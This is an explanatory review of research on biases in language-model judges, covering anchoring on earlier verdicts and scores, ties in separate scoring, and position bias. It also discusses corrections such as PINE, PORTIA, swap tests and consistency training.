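Developers often have a model score many answers in one conversation, because repeating the instructions for each answer costs more. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 answered questions. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each condition ten times and collected 84,088 replies.

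| Earlier verdicts | Change in share of "yes" | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 points | 0.33 |
| Evenly split | +10.1 points | 0.33 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 points | 0.20 |

The effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. All three histories made "yes" more likely than in a fresh conversation, and the mostly negative history increased its likelihood the most.

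Answers shifted towards "yes" after every type of history, although Temkit describes the overall effect as a pull towards "no". Temkit's bias score tracks the share of "no" after mostly negative and evenly split histories, and the share of "yes" after mostly positive ones. The share of "no" fell and the share of "yes" rose. In one example, a comment called an idea the dumbest the writer had ever heard. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment ten times out of ten when it saw it alone, but accepted it ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history.

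The overall effect size of −0.17 is also too small because it averages shifts recorded with opposite signs. When all shifts are measured in the same direction, the average is 8.9 points towards "yes". The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of all cases and in 29.3% of cases about code.

Earlier judgments mattered more than the length of the conversation. On the code questions, 50 balanced verdicts moved GPT-4.1 Nano by 30 points and Llama 3.2 3B by 45. Fifty factual questions and answers moved them by only 5 and 18 points.

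Temkit also placed five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 verdicts, and found no difference. This is weak evidence that their position doesn't matter, because the other 45 verdicts were balanced and the average shift of 36 to 39 points was about what balanced verdicts produced by themselves.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, provide a cleaner test of whether accepting one answer makes a judge more or less likely to accept the next. Three judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

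Some of that gap would appear without any order effect. Each batch contains every proposal once, so after a weak proposal the other 29 are slightly better on average. This can account for at most about 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points (1/29). Li and Ding also fitted a model that allows for each proposal's quality and each batch's strictness, and in it an acceptance still lowered the chance of another for all three judges.

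Both studies therefore suggest a contrast effect, in which an item does better after a poor one. Li and Ding's results suggest that recent verdicts matter more than Temkit's test implies. Each Gemini 2.5 Flash verdict depended only on the verdict just before it, while each Claude Haiku 4.5 verdict depended on the previous three.

Shuffling the batches and averaging is enough to find the best proposal if it is clearly better than the rest. It can still misstate how much better one group of proposals is than another, because equal shifts in log-odds do not produce equal shifts in acceptance rates. Scoring each answer in a fresh conversation avoids this problem because the verdicts are independent, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

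### A visible score from an earlier round

A judge scoring a revised answer may see the previous version's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a score affects eight judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts gave no history, some called the text a revision, and others added an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

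The full set of details lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges, compared with prompts that gave no history. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

The earlier score may not have caused these drops, because the same prompts also added the attempt number. A better test varied only the earlier score, and GPT-4.1's results differed between tasks. On one piece of creative writing, the likely first digit of its score was the same for earlier scores from 1.0 to 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points, so the number itself had an effect there. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would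 raise the next one.

An earlier label can also mislead a judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly with no history, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On 219 other samples, a false label and the details around it lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

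A warning to disregard the earlier verdict removed the loss on those 219 samples, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label. The warning did not reduce the effect on scores. The earlier score and its accompanying details lowered GPT-4.1's score for the summary by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is safer when the judge doesn't need them.

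### Ties and lost differences

Separate scoring can also hide differences that the judge would detect in a direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

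Landesberg then tried both methods on the same 7,000 pairs. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of them, and direct comparisons on 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison, though both shares are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these, so GPT-5 could detect differences in many of the pairs that had tied.

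Vision-language judges have the same problem. In *GenArena* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B scored edited images one at a time from 0 to 10. It gave both images in a pair the same score 23.5% of the time and scored the worse image higher 18.2% of the time.

A finer scale helps a little. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that moving from 5 points to 100 reduced conflicts between single scores and pairwise verdicts by up to 5.2 percentage points. But a judge may not use every available score, and GPT-5 did not.

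When Kim and colleagues used Prometheus to choose between two answers, they broke ties by scoring both again, with some randomness, until one scored higher. This always produces a winner, but chance plays a large part in the choice when the judge rates the answers about equally.

When two answers get tied scores, it is sometimes better to leave the tie than to force a choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. Yet when it had to pick a winner, its choice often changed between reruns. In Landesberg's experiment, direct comparison of the tied pairs was right 94.1% of the time when the reference labels were far apart, but only 66.3% when they were close.

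## Experiments that alter the model's attention

Swapping two answers shows that their order changes a judge's verdict, but not how it does so. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect to two parts of the model and introduces PINE, a method that changes both so that the judge returns the same verdict in either order.

### Where order enters the calculation

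Current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in many layers. Most operations in a layer handle each token separately, so they give the same result wherever the token is. Tokens exchange information only through attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Order matters in two parts of this step:

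- Causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.
- Position encoding changes the weights according to where the tokens are. With rotary encoding, the most popular kind, the weight tends to fall as the distance between two tokens grows.

In a prompt with three segments, A, B and C, followed by the token where the judge gives its verdict, A's tokens draw only on A, B's on A and B, and C's on all three. Rewriting a segment can therefore change how the model represents later segments but not earlier ones. In a pairwise prompt, the model processes the first answer without any information about the second, but has information about the first when it processes the second.

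Stacking layers increases the influence of early text. Suppose each segment is a single token, and each token spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to. The table shows how much of the information at the verdict token comes from each source.

| Layers | A | B | C | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

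After one layer, B and C contain some information from A, so in the next layer that information reaches the verdict token through them as well as directly from A.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. With causal attention and no position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes, however, that large modern models show no such collapse onto the first token. It develops a theory that includes residual connections, which add the output of attention to the information a token already has instead of replacing that information.

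*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) combines the even attention in the table with residual connections. The start and end of the prompt then have the most influence, even before training and without position encoding. At the end, however, only the final token has this extra influence. In a judging prompt, that token is usually part of the instructions or formatting, so this result doesn't explain why a judge would favour the second answer.

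Position encoding can favour later text. Wu and colleagues analyse a simple kind in which the attention weight is multiplied by e^(−*m*) for each token of distance. In a network of *t* + 1 layers, the most influential text is then about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens back. With *m* = 0.1, this distance is 95 tokens for 11 layers and 285 for 31. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a steeper decay moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding decays more gently but competes with causal attention in the same way.

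### How PINE makes the order irrelevant

PINE requires a prompt with a fixed beginning, a set of candidates and a fixed ending. It changes attention in three steps:

1. The candidates attend to each other in both directions. Inside each candidate, a token still sees only the tokens before it.
2. The model measures how strongly each candidate attends to every other one, with position encoding switched off. It divides the result by the length of the candidate receiving the attention. In early trials without this division, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the position bias turned into a length bias.
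3. The model assigns new position numbers. The candidate that is attending counts as the last, because in training a token only ever looks back. The other candidates come before it, and those that receive the most attention are nearest.

Suppose candidate A attends more strongly to B than to C. When A is attending, the order is C, B, A. When B is attending, B comes last. Each token after the candidates, including the verdict, has its own order, determined by the same rule. The text stays in place while the position numbers change, and these numbers can differ from layer to layer.

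With only two candidates, the model processes each one as if the other came before it, so it uses information from each when processing the other. The attention values affect the order only for the tokens that follow the candidates.

The verdict can't depend on the original order of the candidates, and we can prove this layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's numbers depend only on which token it is. If every token has the same numbers at the start of a layer whatever the order, then the attention strengths in step 2 are also the same, because they depend only on these numbers, and so are the positions in step 3. Attention therefore gives the same output. The remaining operations handle each token separately, so the next layer also starts with the same numbers. This holds through every layer, so the verdict is the same.

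This guarantee assumes that each candidate keeps its label when it moves. If the first answer is always called "Assistant A", swapping the answers also swaps their labels, and PINE can't remove a preference for the letter A like the one Claude-v1 showed in 2023.

Rounding can also break the guarantee. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, tested PINE on questions with 30 documents and found that on average only 17.3 of the 30 attention values were distinct. The original order can then decide the ties. This had little effect on accuracy, and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 53.7% and 54.8% wherever the document with the answer was. RoToR avoids most ties by sorting the documents once, for example alphabetically, and rotating that order so that each document in turn comes last. It took 43% less time than PINE with 30 documents, but Yoon and colleagues did not test it on judging.

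### Results on judging

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested nine judges on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers maths and code. The "average" column is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
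| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
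| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Every judge scored higher with PINE than with the shuffled order, by 7.1 points on average. With PINE, Llama-3-70B scored higher than GPT-4o without correction, which had 86.6% on the public leaderboard.

The shuffled scores may make this gain look too large. A random mix of the two orders should score close to their average, but for four judges the shuffled score is lower than the score for either order. The columns may differ in some other way, such as how they weight maths and code. Compared with the average of the two orders, PINE's gain is about 3.5 points, and Qwen1.5-72B loses almost 7.

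The gains were smaller on RewardBench as a whole, at 1.7 points over the shuffled order and 0.8 over the average of the two orders. Some judges had less bias to remove outside the reasoning section. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 27.6% of reasoning pairs but only 10.3% of chat pairs. PINE also caused new errors. Some judges answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses, or ignored the required format. On safety questions, they gave too much weight to helpfulness. A likely reason is that PINE runs the model with attention patterns that did not occur in training.

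Letting the candidates attend to each other was important. With Llama-3-8B, PINE scored 73.4% on the reasoning section, while three methods that blocked attention between candidates scored only 55% to 57%. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) blocks this attention when ranking recommendations, so each item's score depends only on the item and the shared context. This is similar to judging several candidates pointwise in one call, and the model cannot compare them directly.

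### Cost and access to the model

When judging pairs, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary call, so it saves no time over judging both orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested order permutation on two judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. PINE scored higher than order permutation by 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively on the full benchmark, and by 4.4 and 4.8 points on reasoning.

PINE could save more time when there are many candidates. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as an ordinary call, whereas a full rotation would need 20 calls. Memory use hardly changed. The code was not optimised, so PINE could run faster than it did in these tests.

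PINE changes attention in every layer, so a developer who uses it needs the model's weights and control over the code that runs the model. Open models such as Llama and Qwen allow this, but judges available only through an online interface do not.

PINE's fixed prompt format is another limitation. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) used PINE with Qwen1.5-32B as one member of a panel of judges. It could not use PINE for the meta-judge, which reads the panel's views and gives a final verdict, because the meta-judge's prompt did not fit the format.

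### Why PINE suits answers but not sentences

Swapping two whole answers loses no information, but the sentences within an answer usually depend on each other. For example, "The first trial found no benefit. A larger trial reversed that result" makes sense only in that order, because "that result" refers to the previous sentence. Treating the sentences as an unordered set would hide which result the larger trial reversed. It could also make a sound proof look the same as one that uses a conclusion before deriving it.

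Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested PINE on maths problems from a set designed to have interchangeable conditions. Order still mattered in more than half of the 220 problems they started with, which they removed because they read badly after reordering, for example when a pronoun came before the name it referred to. On the remaining 95, PINE raised accuracy by 12.6 points for Qwen1.5-7B and 5.3 points for Qwen1.5-110B.

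Some lists of short options also have a fixed order; for example, "None of the above" makes sense only after the other options. Yoon and colleagues handle such cases by running both the ordinary and the order-invariant model and using the more confident answer.

PINE keeps causal attention inside each candidate, so it doesn't correct the weight given to content early in a candidate. It also couldn't correct the early-sentence bias in the caption studies, where the proposed cause is that opening sentences have more likely wording.

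### What training adds

Attention and position encoding allow order to affect a verdict, but training influences which positions benefit. Wu and colleagues tested this by training small attention-only networks to label a new item after seeing eight labelled items, at least one of which was from the same class. When the relevant item was equally likely to appear in any position during training, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly. Position encoding reduced this preference.

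In a second experiment, the relevant item in the training data was always first or last. Networks with causal attention but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst when the relevant item was in the middle. This "lost in the middle" pattern did not appear when the training data had no position bias.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained larger models from scratch: two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They used two memory tasks with lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, while in running span it had to repeat only the last one to seven words.

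Free recall produced primacy in the order of recall. The models usually started from the beginning of the list, although they remembered nearly all of it. Running span produced recency. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything but started from either the beginning or the end.

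The team then trained two other kinds of model on free recall. T5, an encoder-decoder that processes the whole input with attention in both directions before it writes, showed no primacy and was about equally likely to start recalling from any position in the list. A recurrent network, which processes one item at a time, showed strong primacy, as did GPT-2 and Llama, which are decoder models with causal attention throughout. One-way processing therefore seems to matter more than causal attention in particular. These models also differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would change only the direction of attention in one model.

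Primacy in this experiment also differs from primacy in judging. The model was allowed to list the words in any order, so starting with the first word was not a mistake, whereas a judge that picks the first answer because of its position may choose the worse one.

### Answering from the first passage

Models that answer questions from retrieved text can make errors because of where a passage appears. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models ten Wikipedia passages and a question about an image. One passage contained the answer, and they moved only that passage, keeping the others in the same order. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 496 questions.

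| Parameters | Passage first | Passage in the middle | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| 7 billion | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| 32 billion | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

Accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the passage came first than when it came last, across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Removing the image did not shrink the gap in any of the three combinations tested, so the effect doesn't depend on the image.

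A model might also take answers from the first passage because search systems put the most relevant result first. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested this by putting the right passage last and reversing the order of the nine wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then took 73 wrong answers from the least relevant passage, which was now first, and only 7 from the most relevant wrong one. This is strong evidence that position affects the model's answers.

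Including the answer in a second passage did little to help when the first passage already contained it. On 240 questions, accuracy was 50.8% when only the first passage contained the answer and 53.8% when the first and last both did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the fifth and last passages contained the answer, accuracy was only 41.7%. The experiments don't show why. Liu, Gu and colleagues suggest the models' instruction training as one possible cause but did not test it.

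Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, ran an experiment closer to pairwise judging. Fitch gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had it choose one. Fitch swapped the order of the documents and also which word each recommended, to separate the effect of position from a preference for one of the words.

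The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt. It would choose the first of two otherwise equal documents between 54% and 71% of the time, since *b* in the earlier model of averaging ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Only the documents' wording and labels changed between versions, so the size of the bias is not a fixed property of the model. A label presenting a document as an official guideline or a recent update had about four times as much effect as position when Fitch compared the two directly. The experiment used only 13 word pairs, all about project management.

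*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examined the internal representations of models that received conflicting pieces of evidence. In every layer, the representation was shifted towards the first piece. This suggests the preference arises while the model processes the text, before it starts to write an answer.

### From reading to judging

The mechanism carries over to judging, since judges use the same attention as models that answer questions, but the direction of the bias does not. On the full RewardBench set, Qwen1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. For Qwen1.5-110B, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. Both are decoder-type models from the same family, yet they favoured opposite positions. Claude Haiku 4.5's strong preference for the second summary is also hard to predict from experiments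 in which models favour the first passage.

Position bias varies even among reading tasks. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and on questions with 20 documents. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions when the correct option came first. On the document questions, most did better when the relevant document was at either end.

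The size of the effect doesn't carry over reliably from finding an answer among documents to judging pairs either. Li, Li and colleagues found that moving the answer among 20 English documents changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 points and DeepSeek-V4's by at most 2.7. Yet GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on 46.0% of the creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench.

This contrast comes partly from the measures. A difference in accuracy, like a net preference, can be zero even for a judge that often changes its verdict when the order is swapped. The tasks also differ. A reading question has an answer in the text, but a judge comparing two stories of similar quality may fall back on position.

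Thinking before answering made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy nearly the same at every position in the reading tests. But in LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B flipped more often with thinking than without it.

Attention weights don't show which candidate a model will choose, so they are a poor substitute for a swap test. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from sets of up to 160 candidates. Their choices clustered near the front of the list, although the distribution of their attention varied widely. The models still preferred early candidates when the numbering was reversed, so the preference was not just for low numbers.

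Some measured position bias in judges comes from how researchers read the verdict. One method saves compute by taking whichever label is more likely as the first token of the reply, without having the judge write anything. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this method fails when the judge would have started its reply with something other than a verdict. That happened on 12% to 49% of pairs for three Qwen3 judges, but on under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

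On 924 such pairs, the flip rate was 89.7% when verdicts were read from first-token probabilities and 47.5% when the judges wrote out their replies. The first-token method usually picked whichever answer came first. The judges' measured accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check could easily miss the problem. Researchers who use first-token probabilities to study attention in judges should therefore also check the written verdicts.

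## How other corrections compare with judging in both orders

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and often ends in a tie. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to make verdicts depend less on order, such as changing the prompt, the layout of the answers, the judge's training, the use of its probabilities, and the number of judges.

### Five judges in one comparison

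Soumik (2026), in a third paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested several corrections on the same judges and data. The paper covers nine set-ups, and its main results cover five:

- **One order:** a short prompt asks for A, B or a tie, with a reason. This takes one call.
- **Swap:** the judge sees both orders, and any disagreement becomes a tie. This takes two calls.
- **Rubric:** the judge also scores both answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. This takes one call.
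- **Reasoning:** the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. This takes one call.
- **Combined:** one prompt asks for both reasoning and rubric scores, and the judge answers it in both orders. Disagreements become ties, and the cost is two calls.

The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the label. The MT-Bench labels are human votes on 400 pairs. In each of the 200 LLMBar pairs, one response is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal.

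| Judge | Data | One order | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
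| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLMBar | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLMBar | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | LLMBar | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLMBar | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLMBar | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

No correction was best in every case. On MT-Bench, the combined method helped three judges by 4.5 to 11.5 points and made little difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash with this method had the highest agreement, at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015. With 400 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 to 5 points or so, so most of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On LLMBar, judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy, while reasoning in one order raised it for four of the five.

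Soumik measured position bias itself on 50 pairs of identical answers, as the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. The difference was at most 0.04, or two pairs out of 50, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. With so little bias to reduce, the test cannot rank the corrections. The test is also easy, because judges can recognise identical text and declare a tie.

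The verdict counts on MT-Bench suggest a larger effect. In one order, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 214 wins to A, which always came first, and 174 to B. After the order was swapped, 180 of A's wins and 166 of B's remained, so A lost 34 and B lost 8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, A lost 28 and B lost 6. Random changes would remove similar shares of A's and B's wins, so both judges probably favoured whichever answer came first. A also lost more wins than B with the other three judges, but the losses were less uneven.

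### When a tie counts as a mistake

Swapping hurt accuracy on LLMBar largely because of how the benchmark is scored. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. Judging a pair again in reverse order can turn a correct verdict into a tie, but it can't correct a wrong verdict. On MT-Bench, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so a tie can be the right answer. Swapping there made 16 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts wrong and 19 of its wrong verdicts correct, a net gain of three pairs.

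The LLMBar losses also give a rough estimate of the flip rate. Without ties, the earlier formula for average accuracy rearranges to

flip rate = 2 × (average accuracy − share right in both orders).

If each judge's accuracy in the tested order is typical of both orders, GPT-4o flipped its verdict between orders on about 22% of LLMBar pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 15%. Those rates suggest that position bias is not negligible.

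Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how much the treatment of ties matters. They combined four calls into one vote, using two wordings of the prompt and both orders for each. On 120 benchmark items, the vote gave 12.8 points fewer wrong answers than a single call to Qwen3.6-27B but 16.2 points more cases with no answer, so its accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Tossing a coin whenever the four calls split evenly between the candidates made the vote 5.4 points more accurate than a single call. Some of that gain comes from averaging out random variation over four calls.

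Soumik argues that the combined method also makes verdicts more consistent, because Claude Sonnet 4 had 131 ties with swapping alone and 50 with the combined method. But reasoning alone had already reduced Claude's ties in a single order from 98 to 14. Adding the reversed order to the short prompt produced 33 more ties, and the combined method had 36 more than reasoning alone, so the effect of order may have been about the same. For the other four judges, the combined method produced at least as many ties as swapping alone.

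### Telling the judge which answer usually wins

A prompt can also push a judge away from the slot it favours. Feng and colleagues added a false statement about the data to the prompt: "In this collection, the better candidate is usually Candidate A." They call this a prior toward the first position, because Candidate A was always the first answer. The opposite version names Candidate B.

The test of the statement used 120 items and 12 prompt wordings, in both orders. The position effect is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second.

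| Judge | Added statement favours | Position effect before | Position effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Second answer | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Gemma4-31B | First answer | 0.098 | 0.142 |

Without ties, Qwen's figures mean it picked the first slot 60.6% of the time before the change and 51.7% after. The statement pushed Gemma further towards the slot it already favoured, as intended. Nearly all of Gemma's change came from the 24 JudgeBench items, where the effect rose by 0.193, compared with less than 0.01 on the other 96 items.

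Qwen's choices still depended on order even though its net preference was near zero. The statement partly replaced flips that favored the first slot with flips that favored the second. In the four-call votes, the share in which all four calls chose the first slot despite the swap fell from 11.0% to 4.2%, while the share in which all four chose the second slot rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. Even splits of all kinds fell only from 17.7% to 15.1%, which could be chance.

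Using such a statement as a correction would also require measuring each judge's bias first, because a statement favouring the second answer would worsen the bias of a judge such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which already strongly favoured the second summary on SummEval. The statement names both a letter and a slot, so the experiment doesn't show which one the judge responded to. The criterion Feng and colleagues set in advance concerned slots and ties, not accuracy.

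### Worked examples, reasoning and temperature

In 2023, adding worked examples made GPT-4 more consistent on MT-Bench. Feng and colleagues found that worked examples made Qwen less consistent on 152 items. They measured how far its verdicts differed between the two orders, after removing random variation between calls. The difference was 0.098 when the prompts were paraphrases of each other and 0.167 when they contained worked examples. If order affected every pair equally and there were no ties, swapping two answers would change a candidate's chance of winning by 44 percentage points with the paraphrased prompts and 58 with the worked examples.

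Reasoning has mixed effects too. It helped most judges on LLMBar, and in 2023 writing an explanation first made ChatGPT less sensitive to order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the judgments from the two orders with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference between the two orders' judgments, even when it raised the mean absolute difference.

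The two averages can move in opposite directions because squaring gives large differences more weight. If four pairs each shift by one point, the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference are both 1. If one pair shifts by four points and the other three don't shift, the mean absolute difference is still 1, but the mean squared difference is 4. Reasoning therefore seems to have produced more of the extreme reversals. When the judge ranked several answers, however, it showed less position bias if it made intermediate comparisons first than if it produced the ranking directly.

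Setting the temperature to zero can make a position bias stronger. Suppose a judge at temperature 1 chooses the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time, which is 0.5 in log-odds. The temperature divides the log-odds, so at 0.2 they rise to 2.5 and the judge picks the first answer 92% of the time, and at zero it picks the first answer every time.

As Qwen's temperature fell from 1 to 0, Feng and colleagues' measure of order dependence rose from 0.055 to 0.178 on 40 items, and even splits among its four-call votes rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Across several sets of items, Qwen had 929 even splits at temperature 0, and in 905 of them all four calls had chosen whichever answer came first.

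An ordinary swap test would have missed the increase in flips caused by order. Qwen's overall flip rate fell slightly at temperature zero in all three sets where the team calculated it, because random flips decreased by a larger amount.

### Interleaving the two answers

*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early alternative called PORTIA, which divides both answers into parts and alternates them in the prompt. The judge reads the first part of A, the first part of B, the second part of A, and so on. It then compares short passages that are close together instead of two whole answers.

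PORTIA works in three steps:

1. It finds the places where each answer can be split, at the ends of sentences or between complete blocks of code.
2. It splits both answers into the same number of parts, with the parts of each answer roughly equal in length. The judge compares the interleaved answers twice, once with A's part first in each pair of parts and once with B's part first. If the verdicts agree, PORTIA returns the winner.
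3. If they disagree, it looks for the splits that make matching parts share the most words, then tries both orders again. If the verdicts still disagree, it returns no verdict.

PORTIA therefore includes a swap test and needs two to four calls. Li and colleagues tested six judges on 80 MT-Bench questions, with eight pairs of answering models and three ways of asking for a verdict. The average relative improvement in consistency was 47%. The last column of the table shows the consistency that two independent tries would achieve without any interleaving, 1 − (1 − *c*)², where *c* is the original consistency.

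| Judge | Form of verdict | Original | With PORTIA | Two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Names the better answer | 28.3% | 83.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude 2 | One rating on a scale from A to B | 50.6% | 94.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude 2 | Scores both answers | 47.3% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Names the better answer | 78.1% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Scores both answers | 39.2% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
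| GPT-4 | Names the better answer | 93.4% | 97.0% | 99.6% |

PORTIA makes a second attempt whenever its first fails, so the last column estimates how much a retry alone could achieve. That estimate is probably too high, because a pair that flips once is likely to flip again, but only the first two rows clearly show that interleaving did more than a retry could. A fairer control would keep the answers whole, reword the prompt for the second attempt, and use the same number of calls.

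The paper also reports some evidence of accuracy. In a study with five people, GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with the human verdicts more often than GPT-4 alone did. GPT-3.5 with PORTIA also agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost.

Those judges are now old, and Soumik's comparison cites PORTIA but does not test it. Interleaving also makes a long argument or a story harder to follow, because it keeps every sentence in its original order but interrupts each answer with parts of the other. The consistency figures don't measure this effect. In creative writing, where structure is part of the quality, the interruptions themselves could change the verdict.

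### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

A judge can be trained to be consistent, and may then need only one call per comparison. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models as judges with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several verdicts with reasoning for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The training set has 22,000 pairs in which the better response is known. For 17,000 chatbot requests, the worse response is a model's answer to a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response is a solution with the wrong answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders within the same training batch, and the consistency reward is 1 only if it picks the better response both times.

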